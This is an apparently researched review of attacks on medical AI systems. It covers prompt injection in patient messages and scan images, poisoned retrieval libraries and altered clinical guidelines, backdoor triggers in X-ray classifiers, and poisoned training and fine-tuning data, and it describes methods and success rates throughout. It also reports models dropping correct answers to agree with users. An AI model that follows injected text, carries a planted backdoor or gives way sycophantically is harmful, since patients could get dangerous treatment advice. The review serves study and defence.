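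A doctor's authority also seems to make a false claim more convincing. A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 tested 20 language models on medical misinformation. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that some of the test material was real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models were far more likely to accept misinformation written in a physician's voice. An altered discharge note has that advantage because readers expect a physician to have written it.

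### Tampering with a patient's messages

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether injected text could make chatbots recommend harmful treatments to patients. They wrote 12 scenarios, and five clinicians graded the possible harm in each. In the moderate-harm scenarios, the attacker promoted red ginseng to someone with diabetes or high blood pressure, who might then delay proper care. The high-harm scenarios included ginseng for rectal bleeding and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The most dangerous included thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy and the painkiller meperidine for a patient on a type of antidepressant that can interact fatally with it.

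Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the chatbot assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The researchers inserted their text into that request. The chatbot made its main recommendation in the fourth turn, the patient asked about safety in the fifth, and the chatbot gave follow-up advice in the sixth. An attack succeeded if the fourth turn contained the unsafe recommendation.

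The inserted text was mostly persuasion. In seven scenarios, it used the patient's details to make the harmful product look like a sensible choice. In the five most dangerous scenarios, it attributed invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts to reputable sources. The researchers used each method on different scenarios, so their results can't be used to tell which works better.

They ran every scenario three times on each of three small, cheap models, for a total of 108 conversations with injected text and 108 without it. The attack succeeded in 102 of the conversations with injected text (94.4%). Without it, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 4 conversations (3.7%).

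| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Still present in the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |

All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. It refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, and in three other conversations it did not recommend oxycodone for a cough.

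Lee and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 trials (91.7%) for the most dangerous scenarios and 42 of 45 (93.3%) for the high-harm ones. These results appear to be swapped, because their list has five scenarios in the most dangerous group, which makes 45 trials, and four in the high-harm group, which makes 36. The three thalidomide refusals were the only failures in the most dangerous group, so the rate there was probably 42 of 45. Either way, more than 90% of attacks succeeded in both groups, so the severity of the harm did little to protect patients.

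The last column of the table shows results after the question "is this safe?", which is about the only check a patient can easily make. The unsafe advice was still present in 75 of 108 conversations (69.4%). It persisted most often where the evidence was unclear. The ginseng advice remained in 41 of 45 conversations, compared with 11 of 18 for the pregnancy drugs. The opioid figure, 18 of 36, overstates the attack's effect, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that stage in 10 of 36 conversations with no injection.

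The 108 trials covered 12 cases, each run nine times, so they are good evidence about those cases but weaker evidence about medical conversations in general. The models were also far from the best available, so in October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on three leading models, using only the thalidomide case. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, and the warning against taking it in pregnancy is among the best known in medicine.

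This time the hidden text was inserted at the very start of the conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4 of 5. Without the attack, none of them recommended it in 5 runs each. In the run where the attack failed, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. With so few runs, even 5 out of 5 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 50%, although a chatbot that recommended thalidomide to half of the pregnant women it advised would still be dangerous.

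The attacker in this second test controls code in the patient's web browser, such as a compromised extension, and uses it to rewrite the message before it leaves the computer. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection needs no privileged access. The attacker doesn't need privileged access to the model, but getting malicious code into someone's browser is itself a considerable intrusion. An extension with that much control could often change the chatbot's reply on the screen without manipulating the model. Injection still gives the attacker an advantage, because the model adapts the false advice to the patient's details and supports it when answering the patient's questions.

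### Instructions inside cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues studied an attack that doesn't require access to the victim's computer, because the text is in the image itself. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanoma, views from inside the gut and tissue slides. They asked four vision-language models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

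They placed the instruction in the text of the request, in the image, or in a different image shown just before. When the instruction was in an image, they wrote it in large clear letters, faint letters or tiny ones. The table shows how often each model failed to mention the cancer and the number of responses each percentage is based on.

| Model | Cancer missed without the instruction | Cancer missed with it |
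|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% of 54 | 70% of 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% of 54 | 57% of 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% of 54 | 89% of 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% of 54 | 92% of 104 |

Reka Core missed the most cancers under attack (second column), but it missed 41% even without an attack (first column). Clusmann and colleagues subtract these baseline misses to calculate the attack success rate, which was highest for GPT-4o, at 67%, compared with 51% for Reka Core. Their study is better evidence that the attack caused the errors than the test of altered X-rays on GPT-4.1, which had no such baseline.

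Hiding the text made the attack less effective on some models. With faint letters, the share of cancers missed fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models may have had trouble reading the faint text, in which case a later model that reads it better would be easier to attack. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers with faint or tiny letters as with obvious ones. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm overall, possibly because models are more likely to recognise an instruction as malicious after writing it out.

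Averaged over the four models, the success rate also varied by type of image, from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides. With only three patients per type, a single unusual image could account for much of that difference.

The researchers also tested three simple protections: adding a request to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and check the first answer, and combining the two. None of these worked for three of the models, so an instruction that manipulated the first copy could manipulate the checker as well. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical request reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 scenarios.

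An attacker could reach such an image well before it comes under the hospital's defences. Patients often bring scans from an outside clinic on an unprotected disc, or the clinic sends them through a server with uncertain security. The attacker would need access to the image at one of those points but wouldn't need to know anything about the model. For an outsider, adding text is much easier than making invisible pixel changes that also work on a model they can't examine. But the words stay in the file, where a text-recognition program or a person looking closely can find them.

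### False details that contain no instruction

A model can go wrong even when the added text contains no request or argument. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. One case mentioned a fake blood test called "serum neurostatin".

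Six models each answered 300 cases. A response failed if the model treated the case's invented detail as real, and the models often gave confident explanations of it as well. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reported failure rates of 50% to 82%, depending on the model.

Adding a one-line caution to the request made the models less likely to accept an invented detail. The software vendor Respan gives the overall failure rate as 65.9% without the caution and 44.2% with it. GPT-4o, the best performer, went from 53% to 23%. The caution is worth including because it is easy to add and prevents about a third of the errors, but most of the errors remain.

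These failures are less serious than the ones Lee and colleagues counted, because a chatbot that explains a fictitious blood test misinforms its user but does not necessarily suggest a harmful treatment. The study does show, however, that false text can mislead a model without containing any instructions. Omar points out that the models are misled whether the error is intentional or accidental, so an attacker may only need to add one false result to a record, which a search for suspicious instructions would miss.

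### When the user is honestly wrong

Patients and clinicians often introduce false ideas into these conversations without meaning any harm, for example by asking whether a disease they have read about could be the answer. Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy and attribute partly to training that rewards answers people like.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, measured how such suggestions affect medical answers. They turned multiple-choice questions into conversations. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong one. The user then offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time, each time asking whether the model wanted to keep its answer or switch. The user never argued or insisted. A model scored only if it chose correctly at the start and kept that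 answer to the end.

In a second test, the researchers first left out the correct answer, making "none of the above" the right response. After a model gave that response, they offered it either another wrong answer or the correct one. The table shows the results of both tests for four of the 17 models on difficult real cases from journals of the American Medical Association. The two GPT models answered 400 questions and the others up to 1,200.

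| Model | Correct with all options shown at once | Correct throughout the conversation | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Llama 3.1 lost nearly half of its correct answers when the same options were offered one by one. Qwen 3 accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their content seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.2 did much better, and lost hardly any accuracy when the correct answer was available from the start. But when no correct answer was available, it kept "none of the above" through a series of wrong suggestions in only 49.0% of the cases.

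These questions had a fixed set of answers, and real conversations are less structured, but the experiment still helps explain why injection works. An attacker can give a model exactly the same words as a mistaken patient, and several of these models followed a suggestion even when no false evidence supported it.

An attacker has two advantages over a patient who mistakenly suggests the wrong disease. First, the attacker can choose the most harmful suggestion and support it with invented research. GPT-5.2 seldom gave up a correct answer when a user merely mentioned another, while its predecessor GPT-5 recommended thalidomide every time under Lee and colleagues' attack. The versions and tasks differ too much to say how much of that gap the false evidence explains. Second, the attacker can hide the suggestion from the patient. Someone whose message has been secretly altered sees only a chatbot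 recommending a drug, and can't trace the idea to its source and take it back, as a patient who made the suggestion could.

### Do the newest models resist?

Companies have replaced nearly all of the models in these experiments with ones that are much harder to attack with injected instructions. OpenAI ran automated attacks that hid instructions in the material a model reads during a task. They succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, which also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions.

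Even at rates this low, an attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 19% chance of at least one. The security company Gray Swan measured repeated attempts directly, using 1,810 attacks collected earlier in 2026. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts at a given scenario 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

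Anthropic's models have improved as well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card that followed in September, notes that resistance to indirect injection improved further.

None of these tests is clinical. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra involved coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed to steal or destroy data, break into systems or move money. OpenAI tests Astra's medical ability with a set of tasks called HealthBench Professional, on which it scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length. That score measures how well the model handles clinicians' requests, not whether it resists hidden text.

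A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Medical advice differs from coding more than operating a computer does, so the coding results may be an even poorer guide to how well the model would resist injection when giving medical advice.

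Medical advice also gives software no action to block. OpenAI expects some attacks to fool the model, so it limits the damage by blocking risky actions or asking the user to confirm them. This works when the attacker wants the model to send a file or make a payment. But a model can recommend the wrong drug without taking any such action, and the harm begins when the reader believes it. Automatic scoring is difficult for the same reason. A program can check whether money moved, but judging whether a dose was reasonable for a particular patient takes clinical knowledge.

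Academic researchers have started on clinical tests, including MPIB, a benchmark that covers altered guidelines, but journals publish more slowly than new models appear. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, found substantial vulnerability in every model it tested, but those models were of GPT-4o's generation. The researchers also openly asked the models to write medical disinformation, which is a different danger from text that a patient or clinician can't see.

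## What happens when the guidelines and reports an AI looks up have been altered?

When an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker can also change its medical advice by altering a guideline, research paper or hospital policy in the library it searches.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a doctor asks what dose of an antibiotic is safe for a patient with poor kidney function. The software has already cut every document in its library into passages. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, for example, used passages of 512 words, each overlapping the next by half. A small network turns every passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the doctor's question. The software then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match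 the question's, commonly with a measure called cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here $q$ is the list of numbers for the question and $p$ is the list for a passage. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a value near 0 means the two have little in common. The software copies the few best-matching passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

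The formula does not measure whether a passage is true. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that cosine similarity measures overlap of topic and ignores the quality of the evidence, its date and whether later research has contradicted it. In the years after the COURAGE trial challenged the use of stents for stable angina, such a search would still have found more papers supporting stents than opposing them.

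An attacker can exploit this by editing a genuine guideline. Adding a zero to a dose changes almost none of the wording, so the passage should rank about where it did before. An attacker who can't edit existing documents can try to add a new one, but it has to outrank the genuine ones. When Amirshahi and colleagues searched a mixed collection, 92% to 94% of the ten top-ranked passages came from documents written or altered to mislead. Such documents made up more than three-quarters of the collection, so this result overstates how easily a single false page would rise to the top.

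Anyone can add a document to the open web. According to Science and Culture Today's *Beware of These Two Sources of Bad Medical Advice* (2026), researchers posted papers online about an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", and Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT later described it as real. The papers may have reached the chatbots through training data rather than a search.

### Why the model tends to believe what it finds

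Developers add retrieval because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends, while guidelines change and companies withdraw drugs. For retrieval to help, the retrieved text has to be able to override what the model learned in training. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, a 2026 paper on conflicting evidence, uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which the retrieved text controls the answer despite such a conflict. This corrects outdated answers when the text is accurate, but it also lets false text replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

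*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) measured how genuine and false evidence affected the accuracy of a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On questions about biomedical research, genuine evidence raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 69.7%. On medical exam questions, its accuracy fell from 86.4% unaided to 54.7% after it read a false passage supporting a wrong option. Some of these passages imitated outdated guidelines, and others reversed a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment). Accuracy fell even though the model's instructions included a warning that the evidence might be outdated or unsafe.

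Making the model rely less on the passages it retrieves can also make it less accurate when it needs them. Zhang, Zeng and Xin also tested a method called Astute RAG, in which the model compares the passage with its own knowledge before answering. It scored 91.1% on the exam questions with false passages but only 54.8% on the research questions, where the model needed the evidence. All the main results come from questions with fixed answers. The researchers had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped it detect some of the false passages.

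A document's style also affects whether models accept its claims. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that in the *Lancet Digital Health* study of medical misinformation, models accepted false claims about 9% of the time in casual language and 46% of the time in the formal language of a discharge note. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, thinks models have learned to treat clinical language as a mark of authority. Open appeals to authority, such as citing a senior clinician's endorsement, made the models less likely to accept the claims. An altered guideline doesn't need such an appeal because it is already written in clinical language.

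Amirshahi and colleagues found an even larger effect with GPT-5. They asked the model 27 general health questions, such as whether duct tape removes warts, and gave it one document at a time. The table shows how often its answers agreed with the medical evidence.

| Document given to GPT-5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Reliable web page | 98.7% |
| Misleading web page written by a person | 43.4% |
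| Reliable page with its facts reversed by an AI | 37.1% |
| False page written from scratch by an AI | 2.6% |

Wording the question to favour the correct answer didn't help against the pages written from scratch. The same kind of page caused a smaller drop on 22 questions about COVID-19, lowering GPT-5's accuracy from 86.3% to 31.1%. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained their models harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against misinformation about less prominent topics.

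### When the library also contains the truth

A real system usually retrieves several passages, and some of them will probably be genuine. Amirshahi and colleagues tested how GPT-4.1 handles such a mixture, using general health questions worded to favour the correct answer. The model was right 92.5% of the time with no documents and 1.7% of the time with only a false page written from scratch. Adding a reliable page raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. The proportion of reliable passages mattered more than their order. The model was right every time when eight of ten passages were reliable, and 4% of the time when eight were false.

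A single false page should therefore do less damage in a library with many documents on the same topic. But a hospital's own dosing policy may be the only document on its subject, in which case nothing would contradict an altered version. A wrong dose might not reveal the attack, because these tools also make such errors on their own. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a dangerously high dose from OpenEvidence, with no suggestion of tampering.

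The order of the documents can also change the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts*, a 2026 study of six open models, found that swapping the order of a correct document and a contradictory one changed both the models' answers and their confidence. In *HealthContradict*, a 2025 study of conflicting biomedical evidence, two models did better, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better, when the correct information came later.

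### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered one

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested whether models can recognise an altered guideline when the original is next to it. They wrote 500 short cases set in emergency departments and hospital wards, each with a question that called for a guideline. They took an excerpt from a real guideline and made a second version with one harmful or misleading change. They gave each of 21 models the case and both excerpts, in random order, and asked it to pick the more trustworthy one.

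The models picked the altered excerpt in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The results depended heavily on what the researchers had changed.

| Change to the guideline | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information deleted | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed or violated | 54.9% |
| Dose altered | 54.2% |
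| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False mark of authority added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Command to the model inserted | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Labelled as an archived version | 11.9% |

The first four changes in the table are the most likely to injure a patient, and the models did slightly worse than chance on all of them. The counts behind these percentages add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500, so the overall rate is more reliable than the rates for each type of change.

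The models usually failed because they didn't detect the change. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, they described the two excerpts as equivalent. In one case, a 78-year-old man taking the blood thinner apixaban had bleeding in the brain. The altered guideline named the wrong drug to reverse apixaban's effect, and the model described the two recommendations as identical. In another 6.7% of wrong choices, the models treated the malicious text as an advantage, for example by describing an inserted override command as a standardised protocol.

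People may find some of the same changes hard to spot. A medically trained reviewer rated a sample of the false passages that Zhang, Zeng and Xin used. The reviewer rated 26 of 28 reversed contraindications as hard to spot, but none of the 28 outdated guidelines.

The order of the excerpts had a much larger effect than their content. The models picked whichever excerpt came first 72.7% of the time. They chose correctly in 82.3% of cases when the genuine excerpt was first and 36.7% when the altered one was. When GPT-4.1 instead had to write an answer from both pages, it did slightly better with the reliable page second, so the preference for the first excerpt may come partly from being asked to choose.

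Three models that reason before answering chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. The best of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2% overall but fell below 50% when warnings had been removed or doses altered.

This test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models were given the genuine excerpt and only had to identify the difference. An attacker who edits a hospital's guideline replaces the original, so the assistant has nothing to compare the altered version with.

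In other respects, the test may exaggerate the danger. A real assistant can combine several passages or warn that they conflict, but these models had to pick one. In 8.5% of the wrong choices, the model had noted that neither excerpt properly answered the question. A model that chose the guideline without the allergy warning might still have seen the allergy in the patient's notes and avoided the drug, but the researchers didn't ask for a treatment recommendation. They also supplied the excerpts directly, so the models didn't search for them. The study is good evidence that models are poor at comparing guidelines, but we can't use the 40.6% to estimate how many patients would get bad advice.

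### How harmful are the answers?

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, graded the answers themselves. Most of its 9,697 items are ordinary or borderline questions, included partly to check whether defences make a model refuse harmless requests. Only 1,226 contain an attack. The attacker's text is in the user's question in 644 of these and in a retrieved document in the other 582.

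An AI judge rated each answer for severity from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). A 2 means that the answer could mislead, and a 3 means that it could cause serious harm. The Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacks that led to an answer rated 3 or higher:

$$\text{CHER} = \frac{\text{number of answers rated 3 or 4}}{\text{number of attacks}}$$

The benchmark's attack success rate is looser because it also counts answers rated 2. The gap between the two rates is the share of attacks that led to a misleading but not seriously harmful answer. The table shows both rates for Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the 13 models in the main test, with no added defences.

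| Location of the attacker's text | Attack success rate | Clinical Harm Event Rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| Retrieved document | 53.1% | 7.8% |

Altered documents were about two-thirds as dangerous as altered questions when judged by success rates alone, and about one-eighth as dangerous by the stricter measure. But the test set contained only 64 attacks through documents, so the 7.8% represents five answers, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 15.6%.

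The two kinds of attack also covered different subjects. Those placed in the user's question all involved emergency triage or medication, while those placed in documents all involved general health information or research evidence and guidelines. A wrong answer about whether a patient needs an ambulance is more likely to be rated as severe than a wrong answer about the strength of a study, wherever the attacker's text is. Part of the gap between 65.7% and 7.8% may therefore come from the subject matter.

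Emergency triage was among the most vulnerable scenarios when the attack was in the user's question. This comparison is limited because the only other scenario tested this way was medication, with 44 items compared with 600 for triage. The researchers did not test altered documents on triage questions, so we don't know whether a false triage guideline would be as dangerous.

With altered documents, the Clinical Harm Event Rate varied widely between models, from 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-32B to 64.1% for MMed-Llama-3-8B. Medical training alone does not reliably make a model reject a false document. MMed-Llama-3-8B had extra medical training, and two versions of another medical model, Meditron, also scored above 50%. In *HealthContradict*, however, a newer Meditron model resisted incorrect information better than the general model it was built on, by 16.9 percentage points.

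Lee, Jang and Choi's handling of unreadable ratings inflates some of these figures. The judge had to give its ratings in a fixed format, and 27% of them across the study could not be parsed. The researchers counted all of these as unsafe, a cautious choice that penalised some models heavily. Without this rule, MMed-Llama's rate with altered documents falls from 64.1% to 21.9%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rate for altered questions falls from 65.7% to 50.7%, while the rate for altered documents stays at 7.8%.

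The choice of judge affects the results much more. The main judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, so the table above shows its ratings of its own answers. When two other AI models rated the answers to altered questions, neither found severe harm in any of Qwen-2.5-72B's. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was severely harmful. This suggests that clinicians can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show whether the AI judge applies it as they would. The exact rates are therefore much less certain than the general finding that many successful attacks through documents produced misleading answers rather than severely harmful ones.

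All 13 models were open, and most were old by the time the researchers published. In July 2026 they ran a smaller check on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Altered documents led to no severely harmful answers from either model, although the success rates by the looser measure were still 40.6% and 54.7%. The judge also classed about 80% of each model's answers as refusals. For each model, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so the judge must have rated some refusals as misleading, and the looser rates probably overstate the danger. Attacks in the user's question still seriously harmed both models' answers, with Clinical Harm Event Rates of 62.7% for GPT-5.5 and 70.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 64.2% to 98.5% for the original 13 models.

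Every attack of this kind in MPIB starts with the false document already in the model's input. The rates therefore describe what happens after a search has found the document, and the overall risk also depends on how often that happens. If the false document appeared for one in ten relevant questions, a rate of 7.8% would mean severe harm in fewer than 1% of those questions. When the researchers tested whether a search could find the false documents, three search programs consistently ranked them in the top three, but each program searched only ten documents.

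### False reports attached to scans

Some systems search for images as well as text. When a clinician submits an X-ray, the software finds a similar one in a library of past cases and gives the report from that case to a vision-language model as a guide. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, showed that an attacker can exploit this retrieval step without knowing which scans clinicians will submit.

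Chest X-rays look much alike, so an image that resembles a typical one will match many patients' X-rays. The researchers added false records that made up less than 1% of the library. They altered the image in each record almost invisibly so that the search would pick it more often, and rewrote its report. Some reports made a finding sound milder or more serious than it was. Others replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on a scan, or changed the advice, for example from an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months.

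They kept the changes modest because models tend to reject or correct obvious medical errors. Doctors might reasonably disagree about whether a shadow is moderate or severe, so a model is less likely to reject or correct a change of that kind.

The false records reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across five models, compared with a clean library. That average includes many questions for which the search never returned a false record, and the effect was larger when it did. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 was right about 81% of the time with no library and 87% with a clean one, after converting the study's rescaled scores to ordinary accuracy. When the search returned a false record, accuracy fell to 75%, so the model would have done better without looking anything up. Some of the drop may have occurred because the questions that drew a false record were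 harder than the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested only chest X-rays and tissue images, not CT or MRI scans. In the main experiment, the system retrieved just one record for each question, so the model never received a genuine report that might have contradicted the false one.

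## Can a medical AI be corrupted through its training data?

Data poisoning is harder to reverse than an attack on a library, which hospital staff can undo by restoring the genuine guideline or report. A poisoned model learns from false examples during training and keeps what it learned even if someone later deletes those examples. Some poisoned models give bad answers to everyone who asks about a certain subject, while a model with a backdoor gives them only when the attacker's trigger appears in the input.

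### A white square on an X-ray

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a simple backdoor using a public set of 4,708 small chest X-rays, most of which showed pneumonia. Tamang took 47 of the pneumonia images, about 1% of the set, added a tiny white square near the bottom-right corner of each, and relabeled them "no pneumonia". Tamang then trained a small classifier on the whole set.

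The backdoored classifier labeled 98.9% of new pneumonia films carrying the square as "no pneumonia", compared with 2.9% for a classifier trained on untouched data. On ordinary films, the backdoored classifier was right 86.9% of the time and the clean one 86.6%, so a buyer comparing the two would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The arithmetic of training explains why both things can be true at once. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the total error as small as possible. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write that total for a poisoned training set as two sums:

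$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(B(x)), \eta(y))$$

The first sum covers the clean images, $D_c$, with their correct labels $y$. The second covers the poisoned images, $D_p$, where $B(x)$ is the image with the trigger added and $\eta(y)$ is the label the attacker wants. A validation set contains only clean images, so it measures how well the model has learned the task in the first sum, but not whether it has learned the one in the second.

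The two sums barely conflict, because no ordinary film has the white square. The network can learn to treat the square as overwhelming evidence of health and still classify every ordinary film correctly. Adding more clean films doesn't correct this either, since none of them contradicts it.

Unlike the square, a trigger can also be invisible. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BAPLe, that used faint noise as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time on several medical foundation models while preserving their accuracy on clean images. Developers often adapt such a model to a new task by training a short string of numbers that the software places before the name of each diagnosis. The attacker put the backdoor in that string and left the model itself unchanged. People share these strings online because they are small. Khan and colleagues found that a backdoored string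 can also work on a foundation model other than the one it was made for, though this depended on the pair of models and the images.

Backdoors can target language models as well as imaging models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one designed for models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital.

### False medicine in a public training set

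Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of this kind, by replacing some of its text with AI-written medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors.

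This attack requires no access to a hospital or an AI company. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, an attacker could put false articles online around when programs are known to collect web pages for training. The researchers showed that such articles could be hidden from human visitors in a web page's code. One example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

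The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical language models. These benchmarks are mostly fixed sets of exam-style questions, few of which are likely to cover the subjects an attacker chose. They also measure how well a model picks the right option, which is a different skill from writing safe advice.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes instead. Their program compares its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags those that don't match. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall ($R$, the share of harmful content caught) and precision ($P$, the share of flags that were correct):

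$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check runs in near real time on ordinary hardware and doesn't require knowing how the model went wrong. But its accuracy is limited by its graph. It could flag a true statement based on new research if the graph is out of date, and it could miss a wrong dose if the graph records which drugs treat a disease but not how much to give.

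### Poisoned fine-tuning on patient notes

Few hospitals train a language model from scratch. More often they fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yifan Yang and colleagues compared poisoned fine-tuning with malicious prompts. They used 1,200 discharge notes from real intensive care patients in Boston, 1,000 for training and about 200 for testing.

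In the prompt attack, the attacker runs an app built on someone else's model and adds hidden instructions to every request. In the fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model on harmful answers and passes the altered version on to others. Both attacks aimed to make the model discourage COVID-19 vaccination, order unnecessary scans and prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The table shows how often GPT-4 made each recommendation.

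| Recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| CT scan | 48.8% | 90.0% | 58.2% | 88.6% |
| MRI scan | 24.9% | 88.6% | 21.9% | 85.1% |

The two attacks gave nearly the same results, at least partly because the researchers used the malicious prompts to write the poisoned training answers. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to imitate the prompted one. But a fine-tuned model needs no malicious text in its input, so a filter that screens the input would find nothing. Some of the manipulated answers recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, and others recommended MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

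Yang's group fine-tuned a clean and a poisoned version of GPT-4o for each of the three tasks, then tested the general medical accuracy of all six versions on three standard question sets. They describe the scores as similar, and they mostly were. The version trained to prescribe dangerously scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The version trained to order too many scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three sets.

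Two of the drops in score were larger than chance would usually produce, judging by the study's standard errors. The version that prescribed dangerously fell from 67.7% to 61.2% on questions about research papers, and the anti-vaccine version fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on another exam set. But a buyer has no uncorrupted version of the model for comparison, and a score of 61.2% on its own suggests a mediocre model rather than a sabotaged one.

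These poisoned models had no secret trigger, so they are easier to catch than Tamang's classifier. Anyone who had tested GPT-4's prescribing on a few dozen patients would have noticed that most were getting ibuprofen with warfarin. General exams did not reveal the problem because they did not test this kind of prescribing.

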